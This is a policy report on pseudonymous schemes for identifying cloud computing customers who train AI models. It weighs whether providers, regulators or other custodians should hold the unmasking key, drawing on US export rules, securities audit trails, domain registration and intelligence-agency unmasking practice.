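# Who should hold the key to unmask cloud compute customers

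## What the key opens, and who knows customers' names today

Cloud computing is the rental of computing power over the internet. Customers run their own software on servers in a cloud provider's data centres, without buying or maintaining the machines. In the most basic form, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer gets processing, storage and network capacity and decides what to run on it. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule on identifying cloud customers, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security counted about 25 core providers operating in the United States and judged that four large ones dominate the market.

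Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are among the heaviest users of cloud computing. An AI model learns from data in a process called training, which for the largest models occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Many developers rent those chips. Their cloud providers can therefore see who is using computing power on that scale, when, and how much, which governments otherwise struggle to see.

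The US government has given two reasons for wanting to identify cloud customers. The first is that foreign hackers rent American servers for theft and espionage, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote, then move quickly to replacement servers, sometimes through foreign resellers who may not track who their customers are. The same hackers could rent enough chips to train a model that automates their attacks. The newer reason is that the US restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but companies there can still rent the chips in a third country. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces a rule whose stated purpose is to close that route ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI).

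A government that wants to monitor large computing jobs can order providers to name their customers, or it can accept less information under a pseudonymous scheme. In such a scheme, the provider reports each customer's usage under a code and locks away the legal name, which a key holder can unlock for cause. How well the code protects the customer's identity depends on who holds the key. The holder could be the provider, the regulating agency, a court, an independent custodian, or several bodies that must act together.

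### From sealing to opening

Take an imaginary company, Larkspur, that rents 4,000 chips to train a model. A pseudonymous scheme would handle it roughly like this:

1. The provider verifies Larkspur before opening an account: its legal name, its address, and the people who own or control it.
2. The provider gives Larkspur a code, say C-117, writes a short record joining the code to the name, and encrypts that record. In public-key encryption, locking and unlocking take different keys. The provider needs only the public key to seal the record. Opening it takes the matching private key, which is the unmasking key.
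3. Each month the provider sends the regulator a pseudonymous report on C-117: how many chips, for how long, starting when. The sealed identity record goes with the report or into a separate store.
4. An official notices something, perhaps a tenfold jump in C-117's usage, and files a request for the name with reasons attached.
5. An authoriser checks the request against the law and grants or refuses it.
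6. If the authoriser grants it, the custodian applies the key to that one record.
7. The name goes to the body entitled to receive it, and a log records who asked, who approved and who opened.

What counts as good cause in step 5 is a large question of its own. This report assumes a statute already lists the grounds, so only control of the key is in dispute.

The choice of code affects both what the regulator can track and how much one unmasking reveals. If Larkspur keeps C-117 month after month, the regulator can watch its usage grow, and one unmasking links the whole history to a name. If the provider issues a new code for every report, one unmasking links only a single month to a name, but the regulator can't see the trend, which is most of what it wanted. A customer that splits its work between two providers will have two codes unless a central body assigns the codes.

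Replacing a customer's name with a code doesn't make a report anonymous. Few organisations run the very largest computing jobs, and an official who follows the industry could match a job's size and dates to a company's announcements. A code probably protects a mid-sized customer better than a famous one.

The seven steps involve four roles:

| Role | What the body does | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
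| Record keeper | Stores the sealed identity records | Loses them, or passes copies to someone who has the key |
| Authoriser | Decides whether an unmasking may go ahead | Approves every request it gets |
| Custodian | Holds the key and opens the record | Opens a record without approval |
| Recipient | Gets the name and acts on it | Uses the name for something else, or passes it on |

One body may fill all four roles. If an agency stores the records, approves its own requests, holds the key and reads the result, the pseudonyms are protected mostly by its staff following internal rules. Four different bodies could also each do one job. Most of the serious proposals for custody lie somewhere between, and arguments about them become confused when people say "the court should hold the key" but mean that a judge should sign the order. A judge can authorise requests without holding the key, but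 then relies on the custodian to use it only when authorised, because the key works without a signature.

No arrangement for holding the key controls what a recipient does with a name after learning it. Once an official learns that C-117 is Larkspur, the disclosure can't be undone. Until the provider issues a new code, the official will also know that every later report on C-117 is about Larkspur.

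### What a name is worth

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal shows what a customer stands to lose, because it lists what a provider would report about a training run. The report would include the provider's estimate of the number of computational operations, the expected start and completion dates, the model of the main AI chips, and other information on training practices. It would also describe how access to the trained model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) is protected, and list any security incident in the past four years in which someone accessed the weights or source code without permission.

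Without names, such reports provide only industry statistics, but adding names would let a competitor work out roughly how much each rival is spending and when its next model is due. The hardware and training details come close to trade secrets. The security section is the most sensitive, because it would show a foreign intelligence service which companies are about to hold model weights worth stealing, how each one protects them, and where those protections have failed before. These risks are inferred from the contents of the reports, and the harm would vary a good deal between customers. A company that announces its training runs in press releases has less to fear from a named report than one that keeps them quiet.

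Secrecy also harms the public. An official who sees an alarming run listed under a code instead of a name cannot telephone the customer, warn it that its account looks hijacked, inspect its safeguards or order it to stop. Nor can the official tell whether C-117 at one provider and D-042 at another are the same company. The 2021 presidential order on which the Bureau of Industry and Security relied describes foreign actors who switch to new servers and destroy evidence before officials can get information through legal process. Each day that a request for a name waits for approval gives such actors more time to do this. False alarms also last longer when nobody may ask the customer for an explanation.

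The provider normally knows the customer's name already, because it signed the contract and sends the bills. Taking away its key to the sealed identity record would not change that. The key protects the name from everyone else, including the regulator, other agencies, rivals, and thieves who break into the regulator's database. This is one reason some people would leave the key with the provider. It also means that a break-in at the provider can expose names no matter who holds the key.

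The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that when the Commerce Department asked the industry in 2021 what providers collect, commenters said there was no uniform set of data, though email addresses and payment methods were usual. An email address and a credit card number do not verify a customer's legal name, let alone identify a company's owners. If the customer buys through a reseller, the provider may know only the reseller. The gap is likely narrower for large training runs than for cloud accounts in general, because a customer that rents thousands of chips has probably negotiated a contract. Still, a sealed record can be no better than the identity check behind it, so if the provider verified a shell company, unsealing the record will reveal only the shell company.

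### The 2024 proposal

Presidential orders in January 2021 and October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to write rules on cloud customers. Two parts of the resulting January 2024 proposal treat customers' names very differently.

For ordinary accounts, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that every US provider run a "customer identification program". Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect:

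- the name and address;
- the means and source of payment;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account.

The provider would collect the same information on beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25 per cent of it. It would then verify this information well enough to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer really is. Foreign resellers would have to do the same. If the customer and its owners were American, the provider's duty would end once it had established that.

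Providers would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose two years to give law enforcement time to get the records if an account came under suspicion. Providers would have to use encryption or other means to keep the records from third parties and from their own employees without a need to know. So for ordinary accounts, the names would stay with the provider until someone with legal authority asked for them.

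The proposal treated large training runs differently. A provider that knew, or had reason to believe, that a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large model useful for malicious cyber activity would have 15 days to report it to the Department. The report would include a technical description of the run and the customer's legal name, ultimate beneficial owner, address, payment details, email, telephone number and internet addresses, so the Department would know these customers' names from the start. In effect, the proposal combined two rival answers to the custody question, with provider custody for most customers and agency custody for those doing the most sensitive work.

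The proposed rule did not provide for pseudonyms. The closest it came was to define "disassociability" as processing data without linking it to individuals or devices more than the system requires. The idea appears in a passage on exemptions, under which providers that pool threat data through privacy-preserving methods would have a better chance of being excused from the identification program. But the exemption would not cover the training-run reports, so even providers with excellent privacy technology would have had to send the names. The Bureau of Industry and Security did ask for comments on whether companies have privacy-protecting ways to verify identity, which suggests that it was still open to considering them.

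The list of contents shows what a coded version of the report would have to conceal. Replacing only the customer's name with a code such as C-117 would achieve very little, since a credit card number or an internet address leads straight back to the customer. The sealed identity record would have to hold all the identifying details in the report.

The proposal seems never to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not finalised, based on a March 2025 copy. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 order, which was the source of the training-run reports. The President has extended the national emergency underlying the 2021 order through 1 April 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*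 (2026). The extension keeps emergency powers available to the government but does not bring the proposed rule into force.

### The November 2026 rule

Export law also came to cover the same customers. For years the Commerce Department held that renting out computing power was not an export, an opinion it gave in 2009 and repeated in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre abroad could therefore lawfully rent a Chinese company chips that nobody could have shipped to that company without a licence.

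The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that opening. This interim final rule took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, while the public can still comment. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in certain countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

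Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the rule, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, either at one data centre or across several that operate as a linked whole. Total processing performance, the export regulations' measure of chip power, is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits each operation handles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them, a modest cluster compared with those that train the largest models.

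The duty continues after the chips arrive. A data centre that later begins to serve such customers above the threshold also needs a licence. A data centre that was already doing so before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider whether the government will count those sites together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves these customers from the rest.

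The due diligence requirement matters most for customers' names. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. A data centre needs a customer's legal name and corporate family tree to do this, not just an email address and a credit card, so the rule will give many providers more verified identity information than they held before. Both the licence requirement and the due diligence duty depend on who the customer is and who owns it, and neither allows for a pseudonym.

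A test of this kind could in principle work with customers identified only by code. The provider could certify that C-117 has no owner in the listed countries and report how much processing performance it uses, without naming it. The regulator would then have to trust the provider's research into ownership, which a provider can get wrong when a customer is owned through layers of holding companies. Spot-checking that research would be an obvious reason to unmask a customer.

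No country is known to have a working pseudonymous scheme for cloud computing, though some countries' laws may allow one. Evidence about who can be trusted with the key therefore has to come mostly from other fields.

### An invented scheme, with numbers

To compare custodians, suppose a scheme has 200 customers, each with a lasting code. Providers file one report per customer per month. The regulator keeps each report for 24 months, so it holds 200 × 24 = 4,800 reports at any time. Officials make five unmasking requests a year.

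If all five succeed and each concerns a different customer, 2.5 per cent of customers lose their pseudonyms in a year. Because each customer keeps the same code, unmasking one customer identifies up to 24 stored reports, and unmasking five identifies up to 120 of the 4,800. The other 195 customers keep their pseudonyms only if nobody opens their records without approval. If a single key opens every record, a thief who has both the key and the records can name all 200 customers.

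At five requests a year, or about one every ten weeks, an authoriser can spend days on each request, and a custodian can take a week to assemble the right people unless the case is urgent. The low number also makes misuse easier to spot if the log is accurate, because a sixth opening in a year with five approvals would be obvious.

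## The case for leaving the key with the cloud provider

The cloud provider is the simplest custodian because it already knows the customer's name. When the regulator wants to know who C-117 is, it sends the provider the code and its legal grounds for asking, and the provider looks up the code and replies "Larkspur". The identity record never leaves the provider. Encrypting the record to hide it from the provider would be pointless, since the same name appears on the invoices, so holding the unmasking key here means controlling a customer list.

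The best argument for this arrangement is that it creates no new target for thieves and snoops. The regulator's database contains only codes and usage figures, so someone who copies all 4,800 reports in the invented scheme can only guess at names from the size and timing of jobs. Any other custodian needs a copy of the identity records or a secret that opens them, which adds a second place from which names can leak.

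Provider custody also makes it harder for officials to browse customers' identities. An official who wants one name has to ask an outside company for it, and an official who wants all 200 has to make 200 requests, which the providers' lawyers will see. This arrangement is also cheap, because nobody has to set up an institution to hold the key.

### Providers as go-betweens

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious activity. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed adapting these rules for companies that rent out computing power, an approach Microsoft had already suggested.

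Their scheme would apply above a threshold of total computational operations. Providers charge for chips by the hour, so they can work out a customer's total from its bills. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. A customer approaching the threshold would have to prove its incorporation and identify its directors and beneficial owners. The provider would keep those records and report to the government only customers that fitted a "high-risk" profile, such as companies on a US export blacklist or buyers whose funding was unclear.

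Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, developed this into a general role for providers as intermediaries between AI developers and the state. They proposed that providers often keep their records confidential and disclose them only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant. For large training runs, they accepted that regulators might require reports without prior suspicion. They suggested that regulators could get high-level usage data on request, while detailed records stayed confidential until they were needed for an investigation or lawsuit. A pseudonymous scheme in which the provider holds the key would be a small extension of this arrangement.

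Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small companies and interviewed providers to find out what customer information providers hold. Providers commonly collected names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses, though a customer can fake many of these. The type of hardware and the hours of use are much harder to fake, because the provider measures them itself for billing. So the usage figures in a pseudonymous report would probably be more reliable than the name behind it.

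Two precedents count against relying on providers' good habits. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. Private custody alone therefore doesn't prevent bulk demands, and a statute has to limit the government to asking for one name at a time. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Cloud providers may well keep poor records and answer slowly too if they face no penalty for it.

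The US government has since taken up the identity checks more readily than the limits on disclosing names. Both the 2024 proposal and the November 2026 export rule include such checks, and *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) includes know-your-customer duties in a blueprint for federal legislation. None of the three adopted the rule that matters most for provider custody, that the provider keeps the names of customers running large AI jobs until someone shows cause for disclosing them.

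### What the industry said it holds

Cloud companies have disputed the premise that they already know their customers. During a 2023 dispute with the White House over identity checks, they did not collect customers' information at sign-up, largely because of the expense and logistics, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*. A presidential advisory committee's report warned that the checks would do "more harm than good". Amazon's chief security officer helped write the report, and Amazon had an obvious interest in avoiding the cost.

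The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for web hosts, data centres and cloud companies, wrote in its comments on the proposed rule that providers' sign-up systems collect at most what they need for payments and invoices. It said providers rarely if ever ask about beneficial owners and have no system for checking identity documents. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and upwards of $1 million to build an identification program. Providers would also need secure systems to keep large amounts of sensitive information for years, even after a customer had left.

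This conflicts less with Heim and colleagues' findings than it seems to. Most of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's members are small or medium-sized businesses, and much of its complaint concerned blogs, file storage and other services that nobody uses to train a large model. For a contract covering thousands of chips, the provider knows which company signed but may not know who owns it. If a scheme also requires ownership information, the provider will have to collect and keep ownership charts and identity documents, so "no new database" is no longer quite true. But someone has to do that work whoever holds the key, and the provider is the obvious candidate. The objection is a good argument against identity checks, but it gives little reason to have someone other than the provider keep the results.

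Resellers are a harder problem because they may be the only ones who know the customer. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition described resellers' customer lists as closely guarded assets and argued that making resellers share them with their suppliers would do real commercial harm. A scheme could address this concern by leaving each name with the company that deals with the customer. The regulator's request would then pass through both the provider and the reseller, and the reseller might be small, abroad or uncooperative.

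Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected on legal grounds to sending customers' details to the government at all. The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, bars cloud companies from disclosing customer records without legal process or the customer's consent, with narrow exceptions. The Chamber wanted the Commerce Department to explain how routine reports on AI customers could comply with the Act. It also asked that providers report only the amount of computing power and the type of infrastructure in use, not training or cybersecurity practices, and warned that European regulators already distrust US government access to cloud data.

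These comments fit provider custody fairly well, even though the Chamber was not arguing for pseudonyms. A report that contains a code and an amount of computing power reveals much less than the one the Department proposed, and the provider releases the customer's name only in response to legal process. Congress would still need to decide whether a coded usage report is a customer record under the Act.

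### How stockbrokers came to hold the names

The US securities market offers the closest working comparison. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a central database that tracks orders for US shares and listed options from start to finish. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator run it, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Each investor appears under a lasting code, so regulators can see one person's trading across many brokers.

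Under the original plan, brokers would also send each customer's name, address, date of birth and social security number, which the system would store apart from the trades. In March 2020 the SEC dropped the social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers, leaving mainly names, addresses and birth years. On 10 February 2025 the SEC's *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (2025) ended the duty to report those three items for individuals with a US social security or taxpayer number. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), dated 13 January, made the change permanent, extended it to foreigners and companies, and approved the deletion of the names already stored.

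The SEC gave two main reasons in 2025. The first was that criminals had become more sophisticated, and someone who knew an investor's name, address and recent trades might impersonate the investor or the broker and get into the account. The second was that regulators could get the names another way. Brokers must collect and periodically verify them under older record-keeping rules, and must hand them over on request. To find out who is behind a code, a regulator can ask any broker that reported an account under it.

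The SEC acknowledged that this would make regulators less efficient, since staff now have to contact a broker and wait for a name that a query used to return. The loss is greater when an investigator starts with a person's name, because they may have to ask every broker whether that person has an account there. In a cloud scheme, officials would have the same problem finding out whether a particular sanctioned company was renting chips anywhere, which is one of the main things export officials want to know.

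Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed the change on these grounds. It argued that identifying customers quickly was a fundamental purpose of the database, and that hackers could still steal personal information from banks and brokers. The exchanges replied that regulators could still trace any code to an account and so to a person. Both points seem right. The change left less for hackers to steal from the central database but made investigations slower, and the SEC record contains no measurement of the delay.

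Since the 2025 order, exchanges have also gone back to getting some customers' names through "blue sheets", files of trading and customer data that brokers send to regulators on request, according to comments that the SEC summarised. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, supported removing the names but expected many more blue-sheet requests. It pointed out that blue sheets contain social security numbers in plain text. Removing names from a well-guarded database achieves less if regulators then request files that contain social security numbers as well as names.

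The SEC has urged the exchanges and brokers to build a better channel, through which a regulator would submit an account code and receive only the identity behind it. They do not appear to have finished one. PLANSPONSOR's *Trade Groups Push for Overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail* reported that the brokers' main trade group, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), was still calling for a "secure, centralized request-response system" in 2026. The SEC is also reviewing the whole database. SIFMA (2026) wants the SEC to take over its cost and operation from the exchanges, so the body that runs the codes may change even if the brokers keep the customers' names.

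#### Codes that give the name away

The audit trail also shows how a code can undermine its own purpose. A broker turns the customer's social security number into a scrambled value, and a separate part of the central system turns that value into the final code. The same customer therefore gets the same code at two brokers, though neither broker sends the number itself. A cloud scheme could use this method to recognise when two providers have the same customer.

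But the Financial Information Forum pointed out that there are only a billion possible social security numbers, so anyone who obtained the scrambled values could run every number through the same public formula and look for matches. The exchanges answered that they keep these values in an isolated database with very limited staff access, and that deleting them would stop the system from recognising returning customers. The SEC accepted this. A cloud scheme would be more exposed to this attack, because far fewer than a billion companies can rent thousands of chips. It would need to mix a secret into the formula, and somebody would have to guard that secret.

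The audit trail still carries legal entity identifiers, standard codes that lead directly to a company's name. Fewer than 1 per cent of the 4.2 million US companies in the system have one, but about a quarter of the 144,000 foreign companies do. Regulators who know a customer's tax number can also enter it to find the matching code. Both routes help investigators, but they mean that brokers don't fully control access to names. If a cloud scheme had similar routes, officials could unmask a customer without making a request that the provider could see or log.

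The comparison with brokers supports the claim that a regulator can supervise a market through codes and leave the names with private firms. It is weaker evidence on who should approve an unmasking, because the law obliges brokers to answer the regulator's requests, so the regulator effectively authorises its own. Brokers also work under long-standing record-keeping duties that most cloud providers have never had, and they are less likely than cloud companies to compete with the customers whose names they hold.

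### When the company also decides

Domain registration shows what happens when private firms both hold customers' names and judge requests for them. People and businesses register web addresses through companies called registrars. Public look-up services used to show each owner's name and contact details, but registrars began hiding most of this information after European data protection law took effect in 2018. Police, trademark lawyers and security researchers now have to request it from the registrar.

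In November 2023 ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, launched a pilot called the Registration Data Request Service. Requesters fill in a standard form, which the service passes to the registrar. The registrar weighs the requester's reasons against the domain owner's privacy under whatever law applies to it, then discloses the data or refuses. ICANN does not hold domain owners' names or rule on requests. Registrars can opt out of the service, in which case requesters have to approach them separately.

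Even with a common form, two registrars can therefore read the same request differently and reach different decisions, and no neutral body within the service can overrule a refusal. A disclosure may also fail to identify the owner, because many owners register through a privacy service and the registrar may have only that service's details. Similarly, a cloud provider may have only a reseller's details.

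A cloud provider would have less reason than a registrar to be sceptical of requests to unmask a customer. Registrars hear from strangers all over the world with every kind of grievance, whereas a provider in a pseudonymous scheme would hear from one regulator, perhaps five times a year, on grounds listed in a statute. There is little reason to let the provider decide whether those grounds are met. It has no expertise in the matter, and customers would be treated unequally if their protection depended on which company's chips they rented. The better version of provider custody would require the provider to answer valid requests, as brokers must, and have an outside authoriser decide whether each request is valid.

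### Rivals, warnings and forged requests

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the cloud market, and Ramzanali observes that their parent companies are at once suppliers, customers, competitors and investors of the companies that rent from them. These roles create a conflict of interest, but giving the key to someone else would not hide AI developers' names from their cloud providers, which already know their own customers. The conflict would become worse only if one provider could open the records of another provider's customers, which no sensible scheme would allow.

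However, a provider learns something new from requests for names. When the regulator asks about C-117, the provider learns that the government is worried about Larkspur. That information would be valuable to a company that competes with Larkspur or is about to invest in it. A statute could restrict the request to a small compliance team and punish anyone who passes it on, though this would be hard to enforce inside a large company.

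The provider might also warn Larkspur, which could then delete evidence or move its work before anyone arrived. US law addresses this problem in banking by forbidding banks to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report about them. A similar ban would probably work against a provider with an ordinary commercial interest in one customer among many, but it is less convincing where the provider has billions of dollars invested in the customer. Heim and colleagues had Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's to Anthropic in mind when they wrote of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases. They suggested whistleblower schemes, licences for providers and limits on the partnerships.

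Provider custody fails completely when the provider and the customer are the same company. Google, for example, trains models in its own data centres. If C-117 were Google's own AI division, the regulator would have to ask Google to identify it, which would alert the company under inquiry. Providers would have to report in-house jobs to the regulator under their real names, or a different custodian would have to hold the key. The same exception should probably cover customers in which the provider holds a large stake. The arrangement would then exclude some of the biggest AI developers and mainly protect independent customers, whose identities are also the hardest to guess from a job's size.

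Forged requests can fool even an honest provider. US companies may hand over customer data without a court order when someone is in immediate danger, and criminals have learned to forge police requests that claim such an emergency. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that in 2021 Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses to hackers posing as police officers. In November 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were sending such requests from hijacked government email accounts, so a provider that checks only the sender's address would not catch them.

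A cloud provider in a pseudonymous scheme could guard against this much more easily than a consumer technology company can. Apple and Meta have to deal with thousands of police forces, many of them unfamiliar, and are under pressure to answer each request fast. The cloud provider would accept unmasking requests from only one agency, through one channel, and would verify each by a digital signature and a telephone call to a known official. With five requests a year, it would have time to make the call even when a request was urgent. Police, or someone pretending to be police, could still send the provider an ordinary emergency request about Larkspur under other laws, and moving the key to another custodian would not prevent that.

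## The case for giving the key to the regulating agency

Giving the key to the regulating agency would avoid several problems with letting providers hold it. The agency would not have to ask Google about Google's own training runs or wait for a reseller abroad to reply, and its requests would not tip off providers.

The agency is the only body that receives reports from every provider. If usage triples in the same week under two customer codes at different providers, the agency can see both increases, but neither provider can. The agency's analysts read these reports all year, so they should be better than an outsider at telling a hijacked account from a new product. If the agency held the key, they could get the customer's name the same day. Legislators also have much more control over the agency than over a cloud company's compliance team, because they can question the agency's director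 in public, cut its budget and send in auditors.

### From request to log entry

Suppose an analyst notices that customer C-117's usage has jumped tenfold. She writes a request that lists the relevant reports, the legal ground, what she would do with the name, and which colleagues need it. Her supervisor signs the request and sends it to the agency's separate unmasking office, whose staff do not work on investigations.

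An officer at the agency checks the ground for the request, asks what the analyst has already tried without the name, and approves or refuses. A second, more senior officer must also approve. The key is kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use a key without letting anyone copy it. The two officers use the device to open that one record, then send "Larkspur" to the people on the list with a warning not to pass it on. The device logs the time, the request and both approvals, and a copy of the log goes straight to the agency's inspector general, an internal auditor with legal protection from the agency's managers. In an emergency, the process might take two or three hours.

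No regulator is known to run this process for cloud customers. US intelligence agencies have run something like it for years, without the cryptography.

### Masked names in intelligence reports

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreigners' communications, which often mention or include Americans. In reports to other agencies, it generally replaces an American's name with a phrase such as "a named U.S. company". The rules protect "U.S. persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and certain companies and associations, so some of the hidden names belong to companies, as they would in a cloud scheme.

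A reader who wants the name asks the agency that produced the report. At the NSA, only a designated official may approve the request, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The reader must need the name for their work, and the disclosure must fit the NSA's privacy rules, usually because the name is necessary to understand the intelligence or assess its importance. The NSA then gives the name only to that reader.

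John Bash's *Requests for U.S. Person Identities in Intelligence Reports* (2020), a Justice Department review, describes how these requests work. The requester fills in a web form with the report's serial number, the urgency, the intended recipients and a justification. By 2020, two NSA officials, one of them senior, had to approve each request. Since 2018, every intelligence agency has also had to record a fact-based justification, keep the request for at least five years and report its totals annually. The agency's top lawyer must review requests about members of a president-elect's transition team, and the agency generally has to tell the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees within 14 days of approving one.

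The standard would be too loose for cloud computing, because almost any odd usage report is easier to understand with a name attached. A cloud statute should therefore require the analyst to say what she will do with the name. Unmasking C-117 could also identify the customer in two years of reports. By contrast, "a named U.S. company" is not a lasting code, so unmasking it in one report does not expose the company in others.

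### What the 2020 review found

In May 2020 the acting Director of National Intelligence declassified a list of officials who might have received Michael Flynn's name through unmasking requests at the end of the Obama administration. Flynn later became President Trump's first national security adviser, and Trump's supporters alleged political spying. The Attorney General told Bash, a federal prosecutor, to examine unmasking requests from March 2016 to January 2017. In October 2020, CNN (2020) reported that the inquiry had ended without a public report. BuzzFeed News' *The DOJ Report Finding That Obama Officials Didn't Improperly Unmask Gen. Flynn* later made the findings public.

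Bash found no evidence that senior officials had unmasked anyone for political or other improper reasons. No request before election day was for the name of an apparent Trump campaign associate, and most of the election-related requests concerned hacking victims. Intelligence staff preparing a senior official's morning briefing made all but one of the requests that listed such an official as a recipient of Flynn's name.

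Bash's account of how those staff got names is less reassuring. Briefers assembled each official's reading overnight. Several of them, including those serving the Attorney General and the FBI Director, routinely requested the name of every American in those reports, except members of Congress and their staff, in case the official asked. The written justification was typically boilerplate, and sometimes an NSA employee stationed with the briefers wrote it. The NSA usually granted these requests the same morning, sometimes within minutes, and rarely refused one. Bash found no records of when officials looked at the names. The head of the briefing staff stopped the practice in March 2017, but Bash thought that ending it was unnecessary and likely to slow urgent decisions. An ordinary FBI agent, by contrast, could wait months for a name. So an agency can unmask people very quickly, though in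 this case the speed depended on whom the request was for.

Bash thought it would be very hard to use unmasking systematically against opponents, because officials can ask only about people analysts have already judged relevant to a report. But a single improper request would be hard to detect, since a senior official can nearly always give a plausible reason for it. He recommended that requests involving campaigns or transitions go to a central approver and meet a higher standard of need.

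The first of those protections would be weaker in a cloud scheme, because the regulator would have a sealed record for every large customer. An insider looking for Larkspur might have to open dozens of the 200 records to find the right one, and that many openings would stand out in the log. But an insider who guessed well from the size and dates of Larkspur's jobs could find it after opening only one or two.

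Bash asked whether each official, before learning a name, had a good reason to request it, so he did not look at the names himself except in Flynn's case. An auditor could check a cloud regulator's unmaskings in the same way without learning who the customers are.

### Restraint or volume

ODNI publishes these totals for all the intelligence agencies:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 10,693 | 12,613 | 14,174 |
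| Approved, wholly or partly | 9,757 | 11,796 | 13,380 |
| Denied in full | 290 | 300 | 239 |
| Withdrawn in full | 215 | 333 | 381 |
| Pending at year's end | 431 | 184 | 174 |

The 2025 figures leave out one agency that had not yet supplied its numbers, but requests still rose by about a third in two years, while outright denials fell. Agencies denied 1.8 per cent of the requests they either approved or denied in 2025, down from 2.9 per cent in 2023.

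The high approval rate has a plausible explanation other than lax review. The NSA masks names by default even when its rules would let it print them, so many requests qualify easily. Staff can also settle minor problems by email before anyone has to refuse a request, and a request that an agency narrows before granting counts as an approval. A careful office that received sensible requests would report the same totals as a careless one that approved nearly everything.

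The totals also don't measure how many people lost their anonymity, because one request can cover many names. In reports drawing on one major surveillance programme, the NSA unmasked 31,330 identities at other agencies' request in 2023, 12,873 in 2024 and 24,487 in 2025. ODNI attributes the increase in both of the high years to a single report on foreign hackers' attempts to get into critical infrastructure, so a large count may mean that officials were warning victims. Unmasking figures also exclude names that the NSA never hid. Its reports from the same programme that openly named an American rose from 1,243 in 2023 to 2,000 in 2025.

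Better evidence of restraint comes from reviews of the files. Justice Department lawyers check a random sample of disclosures each year, and Bash wrote that they had not found a significant number of intentional violations. There is also evidence that internal rules can change what staff do. The FBI may search certain intercepted communications for information about particular Americans. It ran 57,094 such searches in the year to November 2023 and 5,518 the next year, during which Congress tightened the rules. The number rose only to 7,413 the year after that. ODNI credits technical and policy controls and greater caution among staff. Again, the totals don't show whether many of the earlier searches were unnecessary or some staff have become too cautious.

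With five requests a year, a cloud regulator's approval rate would mean little, but a legislative committee could read all five files, which nobody could do with 14,000. The agency should also publish how many customers it unmasked, how many stored reports each unmasking identified, and whether it took any action as a result.

### Bank reports, with the names left in

US banks include customers' names when they first report transactions to the government. When a bank sees signs of a crime in a transaction above $5,000, it generally has to file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million of these reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. The same database holds other filings, including 21.5 million reports that year on cash transactions above $10,000.

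Staff at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the database. They ran 2.52 million searches in fiscal 2025, and some federal agencies ran another 61.38 million through their own systems. A search is a much smaller intrusion than an unmasking, and many searches presumably find nothing. But the figures give some idea of how often officials will look people up when they don't have to request each name separately.

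Investigators find the reports useful. The tax authority's criminal investigators searched the database in 94 per cent of their cases. Of the investigations they opened in 2025, 88.6 per cent had a bank report or similar filing on the main subject, but only 11.7 per cent started from one. It seems that investigators more often already had a name and looked it up.

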